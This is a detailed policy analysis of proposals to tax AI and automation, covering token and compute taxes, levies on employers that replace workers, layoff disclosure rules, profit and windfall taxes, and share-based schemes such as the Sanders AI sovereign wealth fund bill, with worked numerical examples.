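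In his May article, about ten weeks before he introduced the bill, Casar proposed a different second measure, the computing power that companies use to train and run their models. A tax on computing power would apply to training, so developers would owe it before a model earned them anything, and they would lose that money if the model failed.

Computing power is no easier to define than tokens. A tax per hour of chip time would favour the newest chips, which do more in an hour. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* is a model law against special taxes on AI from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for US states. It still has to define computing power, and it lists processing speed, memory capacity, data throughput and energy consumption among the possible measures. The ranking of two machines could easily depend on which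 measure is used.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, reports that it would tax the AI and digital advertising businesses of the largest technology companies. The revenue would pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, finds some of the bill's choices odd, and notes that it prices "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data.

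A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 10,000 characters of plain English, or roughly 2,500 tokens. A 5-megabyte photograph would count as 500 units, as many as a shelf of novels, although a model might turn it into only one or two thousand tokens. A short question that sets off a long calculation might count as one unit. These figures assume that the law counts only the customer's data and the answer. A chip also has to read the model itself from memory, which can mean moving many gigabytes to write a single token. If the law counted that data too, the number of units would be millions of times larger.

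Whether a building counts as an AI data centre under the 20% test in Senator Warner's bill depends on what officials measure. AI chips might take up 10% of its floor space but use 60% of its electricity.

### Checking the count

Tax officials also need a way to check whether companies report their usage honestly. In the abstract for an INET Oxford seminar, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, Oxford doctoral student Lucas Irwin argues that token taxes may be easier to enforce than other ways of moving taxation from labour to capital. He defines a token tax as a surcharge at the point of sale on inference, which means running a finished model. Governments could enforce it with the tools of compute governance, the monitoring and regulation of the chips that AI runs on.

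Large models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which relatively few companies own. Tax officials could estimate a company's output from the number of chips it had, how fast they could run its model and how much electricity they used. A company that reported a tenth of that estimate would have to explain the difference. The method would work less well for companies that use the same chips for many kinds of computing, or for small models that run on ordinary office computers.

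Irwin acknowledges that many technical, economic and legal questions remain open. His project aims to test token taxes and alternatives in a simulation of the UK economy, in which AI language models act as participants such as firms or households. The simulation could show how firms might react to a tax that no country has tried, if the models behave as real firms would.

### AI inside other products

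Many people use AI as part of something else, such as an office suite, a search engine or accounting software. Suppose a company sells an office suite for $20 a month without AI and $26 with it, and a typical customer uses 300,000 tokens a month, worth $3 at $10 per million. The monthly tax could be:

- 78 cents, at 3% of the whole $26;
- 18 cents, at 3% of the $6 that customers pay extra for AI;
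- 6 cents, at 2% of the value of the tokens.

Under H.R. 10044 the company would owe the larger of the transaction and token taxes, and the transaction tax depends on how much of the $26 counts as payment for AI services. The $6 difference is a sensible estimate while both versions are on sale. If the company withdraws the cheaper one, that difference can no longer be observed, and the company could claim that almost all of the price pays for the word processor and spreadsheet. The token tax would set a minimum of 6 cents, which is one reason to have two measures, but that is only a third of what the company paid before.

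A rule that applied a 3% tax to the whole price of any product containing AI would be simple, but if a company added a small AI feature to expensive software, the tax would fall mostly on the software.

### Business and consumer use

The proposals also disagree about whose usage to tax.

| Proposal | Use by businesses | Use by consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Lockwood's token tax | Exempt | Taxed |
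| Steyer's token tax | Taxed, if large-scale | Exempt |
| Casar's article in May | Higher rate for big corporations | Lower rate |
| H.R. 10044 | Same rates | Same rates |

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses because taxes on inputs distort how firms produce. Steyer and Casar would tax business use because they want to reach companies that save on wages. Every approach except the last has to distinguish businesses from consumers, which can be difficult because one person may use the same subscription for freelance design and to help a child with homework.

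A value-added tax handles this without sorting customers. The seller charges everyone, and registered businesses claim the money back. With a 10% tax, the example firm would pay its AI supplier an extra $20,000 and subtract that from the tax it owes on its own sales. A household owes no tax on sales, so it could not recover what it paid. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation recommends extending value-added taxes to digital services they do not yet cover. He advises against special taxes on AI, which he considers regressive and likely to be passed on to consumers. The United States has no value-added tax, and Bloomberg Government expects that adding a consumption tax there would be politically unpopular.

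Without such a refund, a tax on sales can also be charged more than once along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells $100,000 of access to a software company, which builds a service on it and sells that to the example firm for $200,000. If both sellers count as covered companies, the first owes $3,000 and the second $6,000, for a total of 4.5% of the final price instead of 3%. A single company that did both jobs in one business would owe only $6,000, so the tax would give the two companies a reason to merge. The bill's rule on related companies would limit this advantage if the merged company kept the two businesses as separate subsidiaries that dealt with each other.

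Casar accepts that his tax may slow the adoption of AI, and calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would gain time to adapt. Beraja and Zorzi make a similar case for slowing automation, but their tax was temporary, whereas H.R. 10044 would keep its starting rates in place after unemployment had fallen.

Casar was asked why he would not simply raise corporate taxes, which distort firms' choices less. He answered that company profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from a token tax grows with AI use and so with the job losses that may follow. He also argues that a usage tax works even if employers lay off workers before AI companies earn a profit. That is a good reason not to rely on taxing AI developers' profits, since several leading developers still lose money. It is a weaker argument against taxing employers' profits, because a firm that automates and does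 not cut its prices earns the extra profit straight away.

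## Taxes on employers that replace workers

A token tax costs the same per dollar spent on AI whether or not the buyer lays anyone off. Other proposals would tax employers for replacing workers. These proposals differ mainly in what the firm has to report, and so what an auditor has to check.

| Tax | The firm reports | An auditor checks | The example firm owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll-equivalent charge | Jobs that machines took over, and what they paid | Old wage records, and whether a machine took over the work | $122,400 a year |
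| Levy per robot | Robots in use | Invoices, asset registers and the factory floor | Nothing, because it uses software |
| Layoff tax of, say, $10,000 a person | Everyone it dismissed | Wage records and unemployment claims | $100,000 once |
| Displaced worker surcharge, on a New York model | Workers displaced by AI, and its profit | Why each worker left | Nothing, because it is too small |
| Payroll tax that rises as the labour share falls | Wages and value added | Wage records and company accounts | Nothing, because it has no wages left |

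### How the charges would work

The payroll-equivalent charge taxes the machine as if it earned the replaced workers' wages. It would cut the example firm's yearly saving from $661,200 to $538,800, so the firm would still automate. The firm whose AI services cost $850,000 would lose $111,200 a year by automating, so it would keep its workers. The charge equals 61% of the example firm's AI bill, far above the 1% to 6% that models of redistribution support.

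It is unclear how long the charge should last. If the ten workers found new jobs at their old salary, the government would collect payroll tax on their new wages and also on the wages imputed to the machine. The old wage also becomes a less accurate basis for the charge each year, because nobody knows what the job would pay by then.

The New York State Assembly bill *Robot Tax Act* (2025) would charge only once. A corporation that replaced an employee with technology would owe the state and local taxes on that employee's pay for the final year of employment, including the part the employee used to pay. If those taxes came to 5% of pay, the example firm would owe $40,000. The bill counts machinery and computer applications as technology, so a forklift or an accounting program would qualify, but it contains no test for whether technology replaced a position. It also doesn't define the final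 year. If that means the last tax year, a firm could dismiss people in the first week of January and owe almost nothing. BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, lists the bill as in committee in January 2026.

Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that payroll tax does not favour machines. Economists generally think workers bear the employer's half through lower pay. Suppose an employer is willing to spend $107.65 on a piece of work. The worker receives $100 with the tax and would receive $107.65 without it. Either way, the employer saves money by using a machine only if it costs less than $107.65, so an extra charge on the machine would create a bias where none existed. The argument is weaker where pay can't fall to absorb the tax, for example at the minimum wage. It also doesn't address the charge's other purpose, which is to replace lost revenue.

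A levy per robot suits factories, where an inspector can count the machines. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for a register of advanced robots, which a tax authority could use. But its definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", whereas the example firm's AI is software running on its supplier's servers. Counting programs would not help, since the same model can run as one agent or as a hundred. *Navigating the future of work* (Ahn, 2024) proposes taxing companies that deploy AI and robots capable of autonomous decisions. Ahn thinks this may require giving robots legal personhood, as a basis for the tax and not to grant them human rights. Officials would still have to decide what counts as one robot.

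A layoff tax avoids such questions because it applies whatever the cause. US states already collect wage records from employers to run unemployment insurance, and the tax that funds it usually rises with the benefits a firm's former workers claim. But a restaurant that lost its customers would pay as much per laid-off worker as a firm that automated at a large profit. Employers who expect to pay for layoffs may also hire fewer people.

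Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate HELP Committee, describes how the insurer UnitedHealth offered buyouts to cut at least 30,000 jobs while telling investors that it expected AI to direct more than half of its calls. If the tax covered buyouts, an auditor would have to separate them from ordinary resignations and retirements.

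The *New York Workforce Stabilization Act*, a 2025 State Senate bill, would put a surcharge of 2% of business income on corporations that use AI, robots or similar systems to replace a threshold number of employees or substantially reduce their hours. The threshold is 25 people for employers with 100 to 250 employees, 50 for those with up to 500, 100 for those with up to 1,000, and 250 for larger ones.

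These steps produce odd results. An employer with 1,000 employees and $50 million of business income would owe no surcharge for replacing 99 of them, but $1 million for replacing 100. With 1,001 employees, it could replace 249 without owing the surcharge. The tax also depends on income, not on the number of jobs. An employer that replaced 250 people would owe $20 million if it had $1 billion of business income, and nothing if it made a loss.

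The bill would require employers with more than 100 staff to file an assessment at least 30 days before they start using an AI system, estimating how many employees AI has already displaced and how many more it would affect. Officials could compare the estimate with later layoffs, although an employer that expected to owe the surcharge would have a reason to underestimate. The state could waive the surcharge for employers short of labour, for some farm businesses, and for small firms that need the technology to survive. The bill would also charge corporations that use AI for data mining 2% of their business income, whether or not they replace anyone. Revenue from both surcharges would go to retraining or the unemployment insurance fund.

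A payroll tax linked to the labour share measures the whole firm and ignores individual layoffs. The firm would report its wages and its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose the rate is 7.65% and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point by which wages fall below 60% of value added. A firm with $10 million of value added would owe:

| Wages | Labour share | Tax rate | Tax |
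|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 60% | 7.65% | $459,000 |
| $4 million | 40% | 11.65% | $466,000 |
| $1 million | 10% | 17.65% | $176,500 |

The rising rate makes up for the first $2 million of lost wages, but revenue collapses once most of the wages have gone. The tax would also discourage hiring most at the firms that had automated most. If value added stays the same, an extra employee on $100,000 adds only $3,450 of tax at a labour share of 40%, because the hire lowers the rate on everyone else's pay. At a labour share of 10%, the same employee adds $15,450, about twice the tax at the ordinary rate.

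An auditor could check a firm's labour share without asking why anyone left. But a power station or a company that licenses patents has a low labour share without having replaced anybody, so the law would need a benchmark based on each industry or each firm's own past. Firms could also put their staff in one subsidiary and their profitable software in another, unless officials treated the group as a single firm.

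### The robot tax since 2017

Delaney (2017, *Bill Gates*) asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates about a tax on installing robots in factories. Gates replied that a worker who does $50,000 worth of factory work pays income and social security taxes on it, and that a robot doing the same work should be taxed at a similar level. He wanted the money to help displaced workers move into jobs such as caring for the elderly or teaching smaller classes. He was also willing to slow automation somewhat while governments worked out which transition programmes helped.

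In the same month, the European Parliament voted on a milder version of the idea. Its legal affairs committee had warned that robots might take over much human work and weaken the funding of pensions and welfare. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked lawmakers only to examine funding retraining by taxing a robot's work or charging a fee for using one. Parliament removed the whole passage, including the warning about jobs.

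The amended resolution, which did not bind the European Commission, passed by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions (Prodhan, 2017). Mady Delvaux, who had drafted the report, complained that her colleagues "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market." The International Federation of Robotics welcomed the vote and pointed out that industries with many robots, such as German carmaking, also employ many people. That is weak evidence that robots do not reduce employment, since a thriving industry is likely to both buy machines and hire workers.

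Economists also criticized Gates's proposal. Former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Robert Seamans of New York University argued that where robots complement workers, a tax on robots would also reduce hiring and wage growth.

South Korea came closer to trying the idea. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) described the government's plan to reduce a tax deduction for companies that invested in automation equipment. According to ITIF (2026), the rate for large firms fell from 7% to 3% in 2018. On those figures, the price of a $100,000 machine after the credit rose from $93,000 to $97,000, or about 4%. The government still subsidised the machine and charged nothing for layoffs, and a firm that bought a robot and kept all its workers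 lost as much of the credit as one that dismissed them. Calling this the first robot tax is therefore an exaggeration, although the change in price is about the size that economic models recommend.

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues) found that automation investment fell sharply in the industries where the reform affected a large share of firms. Some of the fall could be a matter of timing, because the government announced its plan in August 2017 and firms had a reason to buy early. But firms also responded when Japan used a tax credit to encourage investment. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms eligible for the credit, which covered productivity-enhancing equipment, adopted more robots.

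ITIF treats the Korean result as a warning because robots raise productivity. For anyone who wants slower automation, the result suggests that a small change in price can achieve it. Whether workers benefit from slower automation depends on the technology. The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* describes a Bank of Korea study in which Korean firms that adopted robots cut employment by about 2% compared with firms that did not. Firms that adopted AI increased employment. They may have been growing anyway, but if AI caused the increase, a Korean tax on AI would have meant fewer jobs.

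Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay recommending taxes on AI tokens as well as robots. He now puts more weight on how the tax code favours machines over workers. He argues that critics who call the tax inefficient overlook the wider value of work, and that a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed." He wants the tax to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. This could be hard, because the same AI system can make a clinic cheaper for patients and replace its receptionist.

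In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates calls the change he has in mind "greater than any in my lifetime". He would reserve some jobs for people, either permanently or until workers too old to retrain have retired. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of AI runs on, disagrees with the tax on robots and tokens but is "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more, according to Fortune (2026).

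### Proving that AI took the job

Payroll-equivalent charges and displacement surcharges both require an estimate of how many people the firm would have employed without AI. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work of each of the example firm's ten employees. The firm could keep all ten and sell more, or dismiss four and sell the same amount. If it dismisses four in a year when it also loses a large customer, its records will not show how many it would have dismissed without AI.

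Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* similarly argues that AI in general sometimes replaces labour and sometimes complements it, and that the effect changes as people find new uses. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, note that even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about which effect will dominate. Using an extended version of a standard model of automation, they find that any fixed tax policy is "unacceptably fragile" because it commits the government to one answer in advance.

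Many jobs disappear without a layoff. If 15% of a firm's employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have fewer than half of them after five years without dismissing anyone. According to Sanders's staff report, Walmart cut 70,000 jobs over five years while its revenue grew by $150 billion. Automation could explain much or little of that, since higher prices also raise revenue. A law firm that hires fewer new associates is even harder to assess for such a tax, because there is no former employee whose wage could serve as the tax base.

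A replacement tax would also miss jobs lost to competition from new firms. Suppose a start-up with two employees and a lot of AI sells the example firm's product at a lower price. The example firm, which has not bought any AI, loses its customers and dismisses all ten workers. Neither firm would owe the tax, because the start-up dismissed nobody and the example firm did not automate. The tax would therefore give start-ups an advantage over established employers and encourage established employers to move their automated work into new companies.

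Some employers have the opposite incentive and blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that technology has made it more efficient. According to Sanders's staff, Amazon has laid off 27,000 people since 2022. The company has told employees that it expects AI to shrink its corporate workforce, but that forecast does not show that AI caused the earlier layoffs.

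### What employers disclose

New York has tested whether employers will themselves report the cause of layoffs. Employers planning large layoffs must file an advance notice with the state, called a WARN notice. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick the box must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and that none blamed AI or automation.

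In public, employers do attribute job cuts to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Giella (2026), who gives these figures in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, writes that either AI is not behind the New York layoffs or employers are not reporting it accurately. The New York and Challenger counts cover different employers and periods, but that seems unlikely to explain why AI accounts for 21% of cuts in one and none in the other. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes the discrepancy to a lack of clear guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer.

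The answer currently has no effect under New York's tax law. If ticking the box cost the example firm $122,400 a year, it would have a much stronger reason to leave it blank. The public announcements might change too, since an auditor could quote them.

Other states ask employers more directly about AI's role in layoffs. Since October 2026, Connecticut has used layoff notices to establish whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. From July 2027, California's SB 951 will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, and the state's labour agency will publish a summary every quarter. The law leaves the size thresholds and penalties of the existing notice law unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Littler.

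Layoff notices don't count jobs that firms never create. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that could begin to fill this gap. Under the bill, businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In late August, its supporters were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

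Under two federal bills, the government would collect similar information nationwide. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the act, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, also bipartisan, would improve tracking of layoffs in which AI is a "substantial factor", according to Osmonbekov.

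The wording of a tax would greatly affect which layoffs it covered. If the example firm dismissed four people after buying AI and losing a customer, all four layoffs would meet New York's test, because AI contributed to each. A tax on layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor might cover only some of them. If the tax covered only layoffs that would not have happened without AI, the firm could argue that losing the customer alone would have forced all four.

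### Letting firms share the gains instead

Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the corrective tax from *The AI Layoff Trap* but would exempt firms that share the gains from AI. They could share them with employees through a four-day week at full pay, with customers through lower prices, or with the people they laid off through a "Displacement Dividend". The dividend would be the easiest of the three to audit because the payments leave a record, although someone would still have to decide which workers AI had displaced.

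The four-day week is harder to make attractive. Suppose that for $40,000 a year, AI can do a fifth of the work of the example firm's ten employees. If the firm dismisses two people, it saves $172,240 in wages and payroll tax and comes out $132,240 ahead after paying for the AI. If it keeps all ten on four days at full pay, its wage bill doesn't change and it ends up $40,000 worse off. The firm would prefer the four-day week to the layoffs only if the tax exceeded $86,120 per job cut, the whole cost of a worker. At that rate, though, the firm would do best not to buy the AI, so nobody would gain anything.

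A partial exemption could work better. The firm could dismiss one person and spread the remaining work over the other nine, who would each work about 35.5 hours a week at full pay. The firm would save $46,120 before tax, and each remaining worker would gain more than four hours of free time a week. Auditors could check hourly workers' timesheets, but many salaried employees don't record their hours.

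The exemption for lower prices would spare a firm that has no gain left to tax. The example firm could qualify by cutting its price by $66 a unit, which strong competitors would force it to do anyway. If it has few competitors, it might instead raise its price the year before it automates, or replace the product with a slightly different one with no earlier price. When other costs are rising, a firm could also claim that an unchanged price is a cut. To judge that claim, the auditor would have to estimate what the firm would have charged without AI.

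## Taxes on AI companies' profits and shares

A corporate income tax applies to profit from any source, so the government doesn't have to establish that AI took a job. If the example firm keeps its whole $661,200 saving, its profit rises by that amount and a 21% tax takes $138,852 a year. That is more than the $122,400 in payroll tax once due on its ten workers' wages, though probably not enough to replace their income tax as well. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, its profit and tax don't change.

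If an AI supplier has no rivals and takes the whole gain through its fee, it owes the $138,852 instead. Whether the government collects that tax depends on the supplier's other costs, and several leading AI developers still spend more than they earn.

### Why AI developers pay little tax on profits

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. A tax on that quarter's profit would have raised nothing. The 3% tax on AI sales in Representative Casar's bill would have raised about $510 million and nearly doubled the loss.

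Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, so taxable profits may not be far off. But US law lets a company deduct past losses from later profits, up to 80% of the profit in any one year. Suppose a developer has lost $10 billion by the end of 2027 and then earns $8 billion a year. In 2028 it can deduct $6.4 billion of the old losses, so it pays 21% of the remaining $1.6 billion, or $336 million. In 2029 it deducts the last $3.6 billion and pays $924 million. The deductions delay the tax, but by the end of 2029 the company has paid 21% of the $6 billion it has earned over the whole period.

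Paying employees in shares delays the tax further. A company that promises an employee shares worth $1 million can deduct their value on the day the employee receives them. If the price has risen tenfold by then, the deduction is $10 million and saves $2.1 million in corporate tax, although the company has paid no cash. The government recovers the money from the employee, who owes income tax on the same $10 million.

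In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz regard this delay as the main weakness of taxing profits. Amazon, Uber and Meta also had little or no taxable income in their early years, and they already dominated their markets by the time they became profitable.

Shareholders owe no tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill by Senator Wyden, the Billionaires Income Tax Act, that would tax such gains every year on publicly traded shares. If a founder's stake rose from $10 billion to $15 billion, the founder would owe $1.19 billion at today's top rate of 23.8% on investment gains. Owners of assets that are harder to price could still wait to pay until they sold, but would then owe an extra charge that cancelled the benefit of waiting. Wamhoff and colleagues accept that the idea faces technical and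 legal problems, and want a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

### Taxing only the excess

Congress could raise the corporate rate. At 28%, the example firm would pay $185,136 on its saving instead of $138,852. Because firms can now deduct the cost of equipment immediately, a higher rate would fall mostly on economic rent when shareholders fund the investment. It would also make interest deductions more valuable, increasing the subsidy for debt unless Congress tightened the limit on those deductions.

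Loss-making companies don't get the full benefit of immediate deductions. Suppose a developer with no other income spends $1 billion on a model and takes in $1.2 billion a year later. If investors could have earned 7% elsewhere, the rent, or profit above that return, is $130 million. The 80% limit on loss deductions lets the developer deduct only $960 million of its $1 billion loss, so it pays tax on $240 million that year and has to wait to deduct the other $40 million.

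A cash-flow tax would refund 21% of the loss immediately, so only the rent would be taxed. The government could get the same result by letting the developer carry the whole loss forward with 7% interest, which would increase the deduction to $1.07 billion. But a company that failed would never earn a profit to deduct it from. Refunds would be hard to defend in public, though. For a taxable loss of $567 million in a single quarter, the Treasury would have to send Anthropic $119 million.

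A windfall profits tax instead applies a high rate to profit above a threshold. The threshold might be a 10% return on the company's capital, which then has to be measured. Suppose a developer owns $5 billion of servers, has spent $20 billion on research and earns $4 billion a year. If only the servers count as capital, $3.5 billion of its profit is excess, and a 50% rate produces a tax of $1.75 billion. If the research counts too, the excess is $1.5 billion and the tax is $750 million. The threshold could also be based on profits in earlier years, but a young AI company has no normal years for comparison.

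Congress taxed excess profits during the Second World War. Firms could base their exemption on their average earnings before the war or on a percentage of their invested capital, and from 1942 they paid 90% of most profit above the exemption. The tax brought in more than a fifth of federal revenue in 1945. It was harsh on firms that had been small or unprofitable before the war, and it gave companies less reason to control costs, since at a 90% rate a dollar spent on advertising costs the owners 10 cents. An AI developer under the same tax would have a similar reason to buy computing power it hardly needed.

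The windfall profits tax that Congress placed on crude oil in 1980 took a share of the difference between each barrel's selling price and a base price that Congress had set, so it was not actually a tax on profits. If the base was $13 and a barrel sold for $30, a 70% rate took $11.90, whatever the oil had cost to produce. Congress taxed newly discovered oil at a lower rate to protect the incentive to drill.

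Congress expected the windfall profit tax on oil to raise about $393 billion by 1990. Oil prices then fell, and the tax raised $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. The net gain was about half that, because producers deducted the tax from their taxable income. The Congressional Research Service later estimated that the tax had reduced domestic oil production by 1.2% to 8% and increased imports. AI prices have fallen much faster than oil prices did, so a forecast of AI windfalls could also prove too high. A tax on measured profit would at least spare companies with high costs, which the oil tax did only through a special cap.

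### Taking payment in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a tax in shares before they earn a profit. A share is a claim on part of all the profit a company ever distributes, so the public would have a claim on future profits from the start, and the company would need no cash to pay the tax. The tax would also reach companies with tax-exempt parents. Since a share in a parent company includes a claim on what its subsidiaries earn anywhere in the world, moving profits to a low-tax country would not reduce the public's portion.

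Companies trained their models on hundreds of millions of works without permission, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a society-wide stake would compensate people whom copyright lawsuits will never reach. They also want the public to have a vote, which it could use at shareholder meetings to press companies to correct biased systems. The argument for voting is weaker than the one about timing, because a law against discrimination would bind every company directly, while a minority shareholder can only try to persuade the others. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want regulation as well.

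Their tax would be charged once, and again only when a company issued new shares, and it would not give the public control. They leave the rate to Congress, but Bearer-Friend used 10% as an illustration in the Tax Notes interview *Taxing Generative AI*. At that rate, a company with 100 shares would have to issue about 11 new ones, since 11 is about 10% of 111. To give the public a fraction r of its shares, a company has to issue r/(1 − r) new shares for each existing one.

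The article describes three kinds of share. A company could issue the same mixture of shares it already has, which is simple but gives the public fewer votes in companies whose founders hold special voting shares. It could move its AI business into a subsidiary and hand over part of the subsidiary, but it might then keep the subsidiary's profits low. Or Congress could design a standard security with fixed rights to votes, board seats and profits.

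### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a version of the idea on June 18 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). His bill would take half of each company, far more than the minority stake that Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed. Wamhoff and colleagues note that Congress has never used its taxing power to acquire part of a company.

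The text of the bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from four kinds of business:

- data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, and some other large ones with dense or liquid-cooled equipment;
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI;
- developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year;
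- researching or making advanced robots.

The plan would affect many companies besides those that sell chatbots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among them. Firms that only use AI would owe nothing, so the example firm would keep its saving.

The company must issue new shares until the Treasury holds 50%, in the same classes and proportions as the existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares outstanding, which creates 100 more and gives them to the Treasury. The stake of someone who owns 10 shares falls from 10% to 5%. A founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes now has 30%.

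After that, whenever the company issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would issue another to the Treasury. Buying back shares would not reduce the amount due. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%, or 150 new shares for every 100 old ones. Businesses that bought large amounts of AI equipment or services would have to report the purchases, so the tax authority could find sellers that had not come forward.

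Many of the covered companies also have businesses outside AI, which they would have to separate from their AI business within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The AI company could not own, finance, share directors with or belong to a company in another line of business. The tax would apply only to the AI company. Axios doubts that anyone can separate AI from the rest of a large technology company, and compares the attempt to separating online from offline business in 1998. A search engine that answers questions with a language model would be hard to classify. The deadline is also very short, since companies usually take many months to split off a division they have already chosen to sell.

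A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone.

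The stake would come on top of the corporate income tax. The government would first collect $21 of every $100 of profit, and half of the remaining $79 would belong to the fund, bringing the public's total claim to $60.50.

### How the fund would pay out

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to distribute 5% a year, or $350 billion, enough for more than $1,000 a person. The bill only authorises Congress to spend that amount, so Congress would still have to pass a law each year or set up a permanent programme. The bill bases the 5% on the fund's average market value over the year, after administrative costs.

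Shares with a high market value may bring in little cash, since many large technology companies pay dividends of less than 1% of their share price, or none. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, $280 billion less than it needs for the payout. To cover the whole payout from dividends, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund. A company that was losing money could not pay such dividends for long.

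The bill states that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling and notes that the bill does not explain where the cash would come from. The phrase could instead mean only that nobody can force the commission to sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz take that view in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* and suggest that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. They also mention dividends, borrowing and financial contracts based on the shares as sources of cash.

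If the fund sold 4% of its shares every year to fill the gap, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 33% after ten years. It would remain a very large shareholder but could no longer block decisions alone. If it instead borrowed $280 billion a year at 5% interest, it would owe about $3.5 trillion after ten years, which is half its starting value. That might be manageable while share prices were rising, but a crash would leave the public with the debt. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any losses because the government pays nothing for the shares, but this is no longer true once the fund borrows against them.

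Payments would also rise and fall with the market. The bill cites as a precedent Alaska's oil-funded dividend, which fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. If AI shares lost half their value, the 5% payout would fall from $350 billion to $175 billion. If they fell because AI had proved less useful than investors hoped, fewer people would have lost their jobs to it. But if they fell because competition had driven down AI prices, the payments would shrink while layoffs continued.

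### Funds the companies propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", also proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the fund would invest both in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to households. It would therefore reach more widely than the Sanders bill. If competition among AI suppliers kept their profits low and the gains went to employers such as the example firm, OpenAI's fund would still share in them. A critique in Tech Policy Press dismisses the paper as a "policymercial" with little detail on what government should do.

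The main disagreement is over the size of the stake. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support 50%. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI offered 5% and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining. The US government already owns 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel.

President Trump has also discussed voluntary stakes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption, in which companies could offer shares in return for lighter regulation and the public would never learn the terms. A later administration could also cancel the deals. Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a law that treats every company alike.

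Anthropic has been more tentative about sovereign wealth funds. In 2025 it published a list of policy ideas that included such funds for a future with dramatic job losses, but cautioned that the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. The Sanders bill nevertheless lists Anthropic as having proposed such a fund. The company's later framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, plans for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. It suggests wealth funds and shared equity only for the last, where the company says it is less certain of the right answers.

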